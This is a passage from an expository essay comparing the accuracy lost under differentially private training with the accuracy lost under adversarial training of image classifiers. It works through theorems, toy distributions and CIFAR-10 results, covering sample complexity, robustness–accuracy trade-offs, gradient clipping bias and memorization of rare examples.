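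The theorem also assumes that no example's gradient exceeds a fixed length, so it leaves out the effect of clipping. The distortion from clipping is not guaranteed to shrink as the dataset grows. This omission seems to be the weakest point in applying the formula to neural networks.

The benchmarks allow a rough check of this view. For a given δ, the privacy term depends on ε and n only through their product, so raising ε from 1 to 8 should remove seven-eighths of the term, as would collecting eight times as many examples. On CIFAR-10, the 40-layer network's accuracy loss falls by about two-thirds over that range, which is reasonably close for a formula about convex loss functions. On CheXpert, the drop in AUC shrinks by less than a fifth. The theorem covers only ε up to 1, and AUC is not a loss function, but the plateau on chest X-rays still fits poorly with a pure shortage of data.

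### Why robust accuracy requires more examples

The best-known result on sample size for robustness is in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper uses a Gaussian model in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is a list of d numbers, equal to y times a fixed vector θ plus independent Gaussian noise in every coordinate. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, while the noise has a standard deviation of up to a small constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, any single coordinate is weak evidence of the label, but all of them together identify it.

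One training example (x, y) is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner takes w = yx as its weights and classifies a new input x′ by the sign of w · x′. These weights are mostly noise, but that noise is independent of the noise in x′, so their products largely cancel, while the small contributions from θ add up across coordinates.

An ℓ∞ attacker can move each coordinate a distance r against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise in the weights doesn't cancel in that sum, but averaging yx over n examples divides the noise by √n. Schmidt and colleagues proved that about r²√d examples suffice for 99% robust accuracy, provided that r is at most 1/4 and not so small that one example is enough. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better than 50% with fewer than about r²√d/log d examples. The number of examples needed for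 robust accuracy therefore grows with the dimension of the input, although one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

The size of this gap depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, and a learner can undo a small attack by rounding each value before classifying, so robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which may be why networks become robust on them so easily. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Schmidt and colleagues found that as they added training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

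The extra examples do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that, in the Gaussian model, a robust learner with enough unlabelled inputs needs only as many labels as an ordinary learner. In experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, the method in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) got over 95% of the benefit of extra labelled images from the same number of unlabelled ones.

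The argument so far concerns robust accuracy. In the Gaussian model, the averaged classifier that resists attacks is also accurate on unaltered inputs, so the theorem doesn't explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Explaining that loss by too little data requires a case in which extra, correctly labelled examples lower clean accuracy.

### How fitting altered examples raises clean error

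In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 100% of its training images correctly, both unaltered and under attack, so it was flexible enough to do both. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. A privately trained network already does badly on its training images. If too little data causes both losses, it limits how well private training fits the training images, but in adversarial training it limits how well that fit carries over to new images.

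In one constructed example, the inputs are nearly always whole numbers and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so a graph of the correct outputs is a staircase. The best predictor is both accurate and robust, because a small shift of a whole number doesn't change what it rounds to. The training points lie on a straight line, so ordinary training fits a line, which is also right at whole numbers missing from the sample. Adversarial training requires the same output slightly to the left and right of each training point, so it must fit flat steps. With 40 examples, the resulting curve is right near the training points and badly wrong between them. With 25,000 examples, every whole number appears in the training set, and the robust curve has lower error than the ordinary one.

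If the correct output is instead the same everywhere, the robust curve is as simple as the ordinary one. Adversarial training then lowers clean error, because it makes the fit less sensitive to noise in the outputs. The view can therefore account for cases in which adversarial training helps. Raghunathan and colleagues found such a benefit on MNIST, which was largest for small training sets and shrank as the sets grew.

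*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the mechanism in three dimensions. A linear model learns three weights, and when several settings fit the data, it picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. The shortest fit is (0, 0, 1), which has the correct third weight but the wrong first weight. Now add the input (1, 1, 0). Its true output is also 1, so it counts as an alteration that preserves the label. The shortest fit to both points is (½, ½, 1), because the data don't show which of the first two coordinates produced the output, and the model divides the weight equally between them.

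The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong by ½. Whether the model improves depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. If their variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second, the expected squared error rises from 1 to ¼ + 9 · ¼ = 2.5. The added example then makes the model worse on ordinary inputs, even though it is free of noise and the true weights fit it perfectly.

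The general theorem splits the change in clean error into two parts. Fitting the extra points always reduces error in the directions they reveal, by 2.5 in this example. But the preference for short weight vectors also interacts with whatever the data leave undetermined, which here raises error by 4. This increase disappears if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the training points and their alterations together span every direction, so enough varied data ends the harm. Training a deep network doesn't literally select the shortest weights, and researchers understand much less well how it selects among equally good fits, so for deep networks the theorem shows only a possible mechanism.

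Both papers report that the gap in clean accuracy shrank as networks were trained on larger subsets of CIFAR-10. This matches the staircase example but is the opposite of the trend that Tsipras and colleagues reported. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement on MNIST to a different initialization, which they say made their training work better. They offer no such explanation for CIFAR-10, where the evidence on small training sets remains mixed.

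### Why robust self-training removes the error

In the three-weight example, the learner had no information that inputs vary more along the second coordinate, so it treated errors in both directions as equally harmful. Unlabelled inputs provide this information. Carmon and colleagues, among others, proposed robust self-training to raise robust accuracy. It uses unlabelled inputs in two stages. First, an ordinary model learns from the labelled data and predicts labels for the unlabelled inputs. Then a new model is trained adversarially on the labelled data and the newly labelled inputs.

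For linear models, this changes the rule for choosing among the weights that fit the training points and their alterations. The new rule selects the weights whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In the example, the ordinary weights are (0, 0, 1) and the constraints require the first two weights to add up to 1. Changing the second weight alters predictions nine times as much, in squared terms, as changing the first by the same amount, so most of the correction goes to the first weight, giving (0.9, 0.1, 1). The expected squared error is 0.01 + 9 · 0.01 = 0.1, compared with 1 for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the one that fits the altered example naively.

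This improvement reflects a general result. The true weights satisfy the constraints, so moving from the ordinary model to the nearest point that satisfies them can't increase the distance to the truth, if distance is measured by prediction error. Raghunathan and colleagues used this to prove that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes a linear model, noiseless outputs and unlimited unlabelled inputs.

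On CIFAR-10, self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary self-training on the same images also improved on the ordinary baseline, reaching 96.4%, so the clean-accuracy loss fell from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points. This reduction is substantial and hard to explain if robustness and accuracy conflict regardless of data, but more than half of the loss remains.

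### Models in which more data widens the gap

More data doesn't always help in theory. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied Gaussian data in which each coordinate has mean μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation s. They limit each weight to between −W and W, and use a loss that falls in proportion to the score for the correct class. Ordinary training then sets each weight to W or −W, according to the sign of the training average of yx in that coordinate. Adversarial training does the same if the average is larger in size than r. If it is smaller, the attacker can more than cancel the coordinate's contribution, and the best weight is 0. (The formula in the paper reverses the weight's sign in this case. Correcting it halves the gaps but leaves the pattern unchanged.)

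When r is smaller than μ, the gap between the two models' clean losses first grows as examples are added, then shrinks to zero. With very few examples, the average is so noisy that it usually exceeds r in size, and both methods choose the same weights. As the average settles towards μ, it still often lands between 0 and r, where only the ordinary model uses the coordinate. The gap closes once the average reliably exceeds r. If s = 2μ, the gap grows until there are at least 6 examples when r is half of μ, and at least 24 when r is 95% of μ. These numbers scale with (s/μ)². A single pixel may be so uninformative that s is a hundred times μ, in which case the gap at r = μ/2 would grow until there are at least 15,000 examples.

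When r is larger than μ, the average settles below r. The robust model ends up not using the coordinate, and the gap grows with every added example towards a limit above zero. This is one of several known distributions in which the conflict remains even with unlimited data.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, asked whether more data can make the robust model worse on clean inputs in absolute terms, not just relative to an ordinary model. For the Gaussian data above, they describe a weak, a medium and a strong attacker. They report that in the medium case, with r slightly below μ, clean loss falls, then rises, then falls again as data is added, but this result relies on the faulty formula. With a weight of 0 in the right place, clean loss falls steadily whenever r is below μ, so there is no medium case. The strong case still holds, and in it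 clean loss eventually rises with more data.

The paper's other results don't use the formula. In simulations that counted misclassified points, error rose and then fell as training data increased when r was between 0.7 and 1.0 times μ. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier that seeks a wide margin between the classes, more data raised the clean test loss at r = 0.7, even though the class means were 1 away from zero in each coordinate. Min and colleagues also built a two-dimensional example that shows the cause. At several positions along a line, points of one class lie at height μ and points of the other at height −μ. A boundary at height 0 classifies them all correctly. If r exceeds 2μ, making an upper training point robust requires a boundary below −μ at that position, which misclassifies the lower point there. Each new training example can cause this error at another position,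 so expected error rises with each example added.

Proponents can reply that an attacker with a radius above 2μ can turn a point of one class into a point of the other, whereas the standard radii are too small for this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) questions on similar grounds whether the trade-off is inevitable on standard image datasets. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports, from measurements on several such datasets, that images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at typical radii.

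The same reply applies to a result on linear regression that would otherwise count against this view. In simulations with up to 20 examples, Chen and colleagues found that the gap widened with more data even at r = 0.05. But the correct output in that problem equals the input plus noise, so shifting the input by 0.05 changes the correct output by 0.05. Adversarial training keeps the original output as the target for the shifted input, which makes the target slightly wrong.

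This defence is good but incomplete, because separation between images shows that a suitable classifier exists, not that a network can find it with the data available. It also doesn't remove the stage in which the gap grows under weaker attackers, and that stage has no known upper limit on real images. However, the loss in the Gaussian theorem keeps falling as scores rise, even when the decision is already correct, so a widening gap in that loss need not mean a widening gap in accuracy.

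### What the view predicts for larger datasets

If too little data explains the loss from private training, then with the network and ε fixed, the difference in expected loss between the private model and its matched baseline should fall roughly in proportion to 1/n. With ten times as many examples, ε should be able to be one-tenth as large for about the same difference. If the difference stopped falling as n grew, that would suggest a cause the formula leaves out, such as the distortion from clipping.

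The view predicts that the clean-accuracy loss from adversarial training should eventually shrink towards zero as the training set grows, provided that the radius is small enough to preserve the label. Larger radii should require more data. Unlabelled images should help nearly as much as labelled ones. No theorem gives a rate for deep networks, and the loss may grow before it shrinks, so a temporary increase would not refute the view. A loss that levelled off well above zero over a wide range of dataset sizes would count strongly against it, provided that the baseline received the same extra data and the network was large enough to fit the altered images.

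## The view that privacy makes learning noisier while robustness changes what is learned

A shortage of data can explain both losses only if enough data would remove both. Tsipras and colleagues argue that even unlimited data may not remove the loss from adversarial training, because the most robust classifier and the most accurate one can be different.

The argument depends on each method's target, the classifier that its training objective would select with unlimited data and perfect optimization. DP-SGD follows the gradient of the same average loss as ordinary SGD. If its target is therefore the same, the noise only makes that target harder to reach, and extra data brings a private model closer to the ordinary one. Adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss instead, so its target can be a classifier with lower clean accuracy. In that case, extra data brings the model closer to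 that less accurate classifier.

### One dataset under both constraints

Tsipras and colleagues describe a distribution on which both effects can be calculated by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability a and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean m·y and variance 1. In this example, a = 0.9, d = 10,000 and m = 0.02.

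The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.02y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. The average then has mean −0.02y, and accuracy falls to Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The same attacker can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.96 and can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 90% of the time, with or without the attack.

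With enough data, ordinary training would combine the two signals in the best proportions, giving a clean accuracy of 98.8% but less than 7% under attack. Adversarial training at this radius gives the weak features zero weight, because the attacker can more than cancel whatever they contribute. Even with unlimited data, the resulting classifier would have a clean accuracy of only 90%.

The result depends heavily on the radius. If the attacker can shift each feature by only 0.005, the most robust combination of the strong feature and the average still has a clean accuracy of 98.7%.

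Now suppose that someone wants the weak-feature classifier but has to learn its weights privately from n examples. Write xᵢ for the weak features of example i. The learner multiplies them by the label, clips the resulting vector to length C, sums over the examples, adds Gaussian noise and divides by n:

w = (1/n) · [ Σ clip(yᵢxᵢ) + σC · ξ ]

The example is a single DP-SGD step on the whole dataset, starting from zero weights, with the loss −y(w · x). The clipping norm is C = 100, and the vectors all have lengths close to 100, so clipping changes almost nothing. The noise multiplier is σ = 4.84, from the textbook formula √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. A tighter calculation would allow σ = 3.73, so the example somewhat overstates the accuracy lost to privacy.

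Each weight equals 0.02 plus an error with variance

v = 1/n + (σC/n)²

The first term comes from random sampling and the second from privacy. On a new example, the score w · x has a mean of about y·d·m² and a standard deviation of about √(d(m² + v)). Dividing one by the other gives

clean accuracy ≈ Φ( m√d / √(1 + v/m²) )

where m√d = 2. With 10,000 examples, the privacy term is 0.0484², or about 0.0023, which is 23 times the sampling term. The formula gives Φ(0.75), or 77.3%, compared with Φ(1.79), or 96.3%, without privacy.

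| Examples | Weak features, no privacy | Weak features, ε = 1 | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.7% | 53.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 96.3% | 77.3% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 97.6% | 97.3% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 90% |

The accuracy loss from privacy falls from 19 points at 10,000 examples to 0.3 points at 100,000. The variance of the privacy noise shrinks as 1/n², consistent with the excess-risk formula for convex losses. The strong-feature classifier's accuracy stays at 90%.

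The table slightly understates the accuracy of private training, because a private learner could use the strong feature too. With the best weighting of the two signals, the private classifier reaches 91.2% at 10,000 examples and 98.5% at 100,000, compared with 98.1% and 98.7% without privacy. At 10,000 examples it relies mostly on the strong feature, like the robust classifier. At 100,000 it can also use the weak features, which the robust classifier can't do with any amount of data.

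### Why no classifier avoids the conflict in this example

One might hope that a deep network could find some cleverer rule that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on this distribution none exists. If a classifier's clean error is e and the radius is at least 2m, then

robust accuracy ≤ e · a/(1 − a)

With a = 0.9 the factor is 9. A classifier with 98% clean accuracy can have at most 18% robust accuracy, and one with 95% can have at most 45%. At 90% clean accuracy the bound is 90%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves, so the bound cannot be lowered at that point.

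The proof starts with an input labeled +1 whose strong feature is also +1. The attacker shifts its weak features until they are distributed exactly like those of an input labeled −1, which makes it indistinguishable from an unaltered input labeled −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that predicts +1 is therefore right about the first input and wrong about the second. The first kind is nine times as common as the second because the strong feature is right nine times as often as it is wrong. A classifier can thus gain at most nine points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gives up, and it gains even less per point on inputs whose strong feature is wrong.

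This argument does not involve the number of training examples, the size of the network or the training method. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that the choice of objective matters, using a support vector machine trained on data whose weak features are at least twice as strong as those above. Minimizing the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimizing the adversarial loss instead makes both accuracies equal to a, for any perturbation radius below 1.

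### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) splits a classifier's robust error into the sum of two parts. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across its decision boundary. With unlimited data, the weak-feature average above has a natural error of 2.3% and a boundary error of 95.4%, so its robust error is 97.7%. The strong feature has a natural error of 10% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 10%.

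This identity holds for every classifier, so it doesn't prove that the two parts conflict. To show that they can, Zhang and colleagues cut the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces as long as the attack radius and gave neighbouring pieces opposite labels. The most accurate classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can always push an input into the next piece, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each.

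Their training method, TRADES, puts a separate price on each part. It minimizes the average of

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖u‖ ≤ r of ℓ(f(x), f(x + u))

where f(x) is the network's output. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalizes any difference between the output at x and the output at the worst nearby point, and it doesn't involve the label. Standard adversarial training has no such weight, because it compares the output at the altered input directly with the label. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much clean accuracy the trainer is willing to give up. In the worked example, if one could weigh the error rates themselves, the average would beat the strong feature only for β below about 0.08.

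Zhang and colleagues varied β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255. Clean accuracy was 91.3% and robust accuracy 26.5% at β = 0.1. The figures were 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. The tradeoff worsened as β increased. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by about 4 points, while raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by about 5. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of β, while robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%.

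The robust accuracy figures come from PGD attacks, so a stronger attack might lower them. On a fixed training set, clean accuracy trades off smoothly against robust accuracy, as it would if changing β changed what the network is trained to learn. But a shortage of data could produce the same curve, because a larger β also makes the function harder to fit. The sweep is therefore useful for choosing β but is weak evidence about what causes the loss in accuracy.

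### Fragile features in photographs

The example matters only if real images contain something like its weak features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for such features. They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an image. A feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, and robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes each image to make y · f(x) as low as possible. In the worked example, the strong feature's average falls from 0.8 to 0.76 under attack, so it is both useful and robust. Each weak feature's average falls from 0.02 to −0.02, so it is useful but not robust.

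To test whether ordinary networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a random class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and used that class as the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It classified 63.3% correctly, where guessing would get 10%. The same experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet gave 87.9%.

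Some robust features might have leaked into the altered images and helped the new network. A second version of the experiment, in which the new class depends on the old one, rules this out as the main cause. For example, all dogs are relabelled as cats. The visible features are then consistently paired with the wrong class, so learning from them would lower the test score. The network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% for networks trained on the original images.

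Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. They started from unrelated images and changed the pixels until an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original training images. They then trained a new network on the changed images in the ordinary way, and it had good clean accuracy and substantial robustness. When they used an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one to make the images, the new network had good clean accuracy but hardly any robustness.

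These experiments show that fragile features can predict the label, but not that they add anything to the robust ones. If fragile features were redundant, adversarial training would lose nothing by dropping them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, come closer to testing whether they add information. They gave one network two branches and trained both on attacked images. The robust branch learned to predict the original label, and the other learned to predict the class that the attack produced. On CIFAR-10, the robust branch alone reached 88.7% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy, close to the 90.0% and 39.9% from adversarial training. Using both branches raised clean accuracy to 94.1%, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary network. A version with fewer training terms reached 95.2%, though its robust branch was much less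 robust.

So the network can recover most of the missing accuracy from the same training images if it may also use fragile features. We would expect this if adversarial training changes what the network learns, but it isn't conclusive, because the robust branch alone might have reached 94% with more data.

### Exact trade-offs in linear models

For some simple problems, theorists can work out both targets exactly. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, study outputs that equal a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs plus noise. An attacker with ℓ2 radius r does most damage by moving the input along the weight vector w, in whichever direction makes the existing error larger. The worst-case squared error is then the average of

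( |y − w · x| + r‖w‖ )²

The extra term grows with the length of the weight vector, so shrinking the vector makes the predictor more robust. With unlimited data, the best compromise between ordinary and worst-case error is always the true weight vector multiplied by a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the true weights have length 1, the noise has variance 1 and r = 0.5. The true weights give an ordinary error of 1, the lowest possible, and a worst-case error of 2.05. The most robust predictor uses the true weights scaled by about 0.52, which lowers the worst-case error to 1.76 but raises the ordinary error to 1.23. Javanmard and colleagues proved that, as the amount of data grows, adversarial training approaches the trade-off curve between ordinary and worst-case error, which no method can get below.

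Their formulas also cover limited data and reproduce the pattern that Tsipras and colleagues saw in neural networks. With fewer examples than parameters, adversarial training at small and moderate radii lowers ordinary error, because shorter weights also reduce the effect of noise in the training data. With ten examples per parameter, this benefit almost disappears, and larger radii raise the error. However, part of the conflict comes from training on slightly wrong answers, as in the previous section's regression problem, and this has no clear counterpart in recognizing photographs.

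Classification avoids that difficulty. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) consider two Gaussian classes in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, with means μ and −μ and variance 1 in every direction. If the classes are equally common and the attacker's ℓ2 radius is smaller than the length of μ, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust, so there is no trade-off. If one class is rarer, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one differ. An attack has the same effect as moving the two means closer together, which makes each input weaker evidence of its class, so the most robust classifier relies more on which class is more common.

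For instance, suppose μ has length 1, the positive class makes up 20% of the data, and r = 0.5. By the formulas of Dobriban and colleagues, the most accurate classifier has a clean accuracy of 88.8%, recognizes 62% of positive cases, and has a robust accuracy of 79.2%. The most robust classifier has a clean accuracy of 86.3%, recognizes only 35% of positive cases, and has a robust accuracy of 81.4%. Lemma 4.2 in their paper extends the result beyond linear models by showing that, for any classifier, some linear classifier has at least as high a clean accuracy and robust accuracy. A deep network therefore cannot avoid the trade-off on this distribution.

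With three classes in a row, the change can be abrupt. If the region where a classifier predicts the middle class is narrower than 2r, an attacker can push every input out of it, so the region adds nothing to robust accuracy. The best robust classifier therefore either makes the region wider than 2r or never predicts the middle class. Dobriban and colleagues show that a slight change in how common the classes are can switch the best classifier from one to the other.

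These results hold for an ℓ2 attacker. Class imbalance cannot explain the loss on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in each class. Under an ℓ∞ attacker, who can shift every pixel at once, Dobriban and colleagues find a trade-off even when the classes are balanced. The best robust linear classifier moves each coordinate of the mean towards zero by the attack radius r and sets any coordinate smaller than r to zero, which makes faint features useless. In the worked example, this rule reduces a coordinate of 0.02 to 0.015 at a radius of 0.005, and to zero at 0.04.

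Ilyas and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect for an ℓ2 attacker when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Their learner estimates the means and variances of two Gaussian classes. Adversarial training estimates the means correctly but overstates the variances, and it overstates small variances by a larger factor. In one setting of their formula, a true variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137 and a true variance of 1 becomes 1.19. The ordinary classifier gives a unit difference in the low-variance direction 100 times as much weight as one in the high-variance direction. The robust classifier gives it only about 9 times as much, so it still uses the low-variance direction but makes much less use of the information there.

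### Clipping can move the private target too

Clipping can move private training away from the ordinary target. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020) give a small example in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*. The number with the smallest average squared distance from −3, −3 and 9 is their mean, 1. At that point the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which cancel. After clipping to C = 1 they are 1, 1 and −1, which no longer cancel, so training moves away from the correct answer. It stops at −2.5, where the clipped gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Noise does not cause this error, and more records with the same three values in the same proportions would not reduce it.

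Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, measured how far off course this can go in general. Ordinary SGD with small enough steps approaches a point where the average gradient is zero. If s is the typical distance of a single example's gradient from the average, clipped SGD is only certain to reach a point where the average gradient has a length of the order of

min( s, s²/C )

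In the worst case, training gets no closer, however small the steps. Private training has to clip each example's gradient separately. Clipping the average gradient over the full dataset would only slow training down, because it would shorten each step without changing its direction.

Clipping may do much less damage in practice than in the worst case. Chen, Wu and Hong proved that it does no lasting harm when the gradients are spread symmetrically around their average, because the distortions cancel. Clipping to C = 1 would also have been harmless in the worked example above, because all the vectors have nearly the same length and would have shrunk by nearly the same factor, along with the noise. Chen, Wu and Hong also trained small convolutional networks privately on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and projected the gradients onto random planes. The gradients were lopsided before training and became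 more symmetric with each pass over the data.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because two-dimensional pictures can miss asymmetry in a space with many thousands of dimensions, and the networks were much smaller than those in the benchmarks. Chen, Wu and Hong also mention that an earlier study of language models worked best with C around 10 instead of 1, which suggests less symmetric gradients. They propose adding Gaussian noise to each gradient before clipping it. This makes the distribution more symmetric and provably reduces the bias, but it also makes every step noisier.

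A better reply is that an engineer with enough data can remove the bias at the same privacy budget. The noise in an averaged gradient is proportional to σC/n, and privacy depends on σ and not on C, so someone with ten times as much data can raise C tenfold without adding noise to the average. The bias shrinks as C grows, according to the formula from Koloskova and colleagues, and in the example with three numbers it disappears at C = 8. Adversarial training has no equivalent option, because the only way to bring its target back to the ordinary one is to shrink r, which gives up the protection.

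The distinction between the two methods therefore holds only in a weaker form. With a fixed clipping threshold C, private training may tend toward a different classifier, and more data alone will not correct this. It is also unclear how much of the lost benchmark accuracy comes from clipping, because noise and bias can each prevent a private network from fitting its training images.

### Do photographs resemble the example?

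Tsipras and colleagues tested their account on MNIST with linear classifiers. The ordinary classifier gave some weight to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as in the worked example. However, MNIST is a very simple dataset, and adversarial training hardly lowers deep networks' accuracy on it.

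Critics can object that the theorem relies on an attacker who makes one class look exactly like the other. In the example, an attacked input is more likely to belong to the wrong class, so even someone who knew the distribution perfectly would be fooled. But a person who looks at an attacked photograph of a dog still sees a dog, which fits the wide separation between classes that researchers have measured on standard datasets. Ilyas and colleagues concede that a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists for some distributions very similar to their own. Ordinary training on those distributions selects an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the perfect one, so fragile features can be present without robustness reducing accuracy.

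Tsipras and colleagues reply that even if a perfect classifier exists for a benchmark, current networks may still rely on fragile features and lose accuracy without them. This is plausible, but it no longer attributes the loss to the change of target. If a network can represent a classifier that makes no mistakes even under attack, then adversarial training with unlimited data and perfect optimization would select one, and its clean accuracy would be 100%. Any loss would then come from too little data, too small a network or imperfect training. The target can explain the loss on photographs only if some images are truly ambiguous within the attack radius or every network in use is too limited to represent the perfect classifier.

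Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things that people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, it makes sense that giving them up would lower accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test, which requires features as useful as those in natural images to also support good general-purpose representations, and concludes that the fragile ones fail it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Fixing a blind spot need not lower clean accuracy, because nothing useful depends on it.

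The 43.7% result is hard to dismiss on any of these accounts, since the network had learned from images whose visible content pointed to the wrong class. Ordinary networks do use patterns that a small change can reverse, but this result doesn't measure how much accuracy a network must lose without them. In the self-training experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues, one network still had a loss of 4.6 points. A change of target could account for at most those 4.6 points, and even more data might reduce them further.

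## The view that both methods give up rare examples and weak features

In the worked example of the previous section, a private learner with 10,000 examples relied mostly on the strong feature, much as the robust classifier did. This suggests that both losses have the same cause. A classifier gets part of its accuracy from small pieces of evidence. Evidence can be small because few training images contain it, as with an unusual breed of dog, or because it hardly changes the pixels, as with a faint texture in fur. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the trained classifier, and adversarial training limits how much small pixel changes can affect the classifier's output. If rare images also tend to be identifiable only by faint details, classifiers trained with the two methods will misclassify many of the same images.

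If this view is right, both methods lower accuracy through the insensitivity their users asked for, so a better optimizer could recover only part of the lost accuracy. The argument is best developed for privacy, where a theorem supports it.

### Why an accurate classifier memorizes examples seen once

Image classifiers often label 95% to 100% of their training images correctly but only 50% to 80% of new ones. To fit the training set that well, a network has to memorize mislabelled and odd images, which is a mistake according to the usual theory of overfitting. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorization can be necessary because datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of example, each appearing only once or a few times. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed close up, in foliage or against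 the sky. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each subpopulation is, and often can't predict its label before seeing an example from it.

Suppose there are 1,000 training images and two classes. Half of all images belong to 500 types, each of which makes up one image in a thousand. The other half belong to 500,000 types, each of which makes up one image in a million. On average, 684 of the training images will be the only ones of their type, 184 from the more common types and 500 from the rarer ones. The 184 types account for 18.4% of future images. Guessing would label half of those correctly, so memorizing the 184 labels adds 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. Memorizing the other 500 labels adds only 0.025 points. But a learner that has seen one image of each type can't tell which types are more common, so its most accurate strategy is to memorize all 684 labels.

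Feldman computes the cost of not doing so. If a learner mislabels a type that appeared ℓ times in the training set, its expected error rises above the best achievable by

τ_ℓ = E[ α^(ℓ+1) · (1 − α)^(n−ℓ) ] / E[ α^ℓ · (1 − α)^(n−ℓ) ]

where n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a type, and E averages over the possible frequencies. The ratio is the frequency one should expect of a type after seeing it ℓ times. In the example, τ₁ is (184 × 0.001 + 500 × 0.000001)/684, or about 0.27/n. If no types had a frequency near 1/n, τ₁ would be close to zero, and the learner could ignore examples seen once at almost no cost.

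Many real collections roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. For 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, Feldman finds that τ₁ is about 0.47/n and that about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, because it has never seen some types. If a learner also guesses on the types it saw only once, its error is about 7 percentage points higher.

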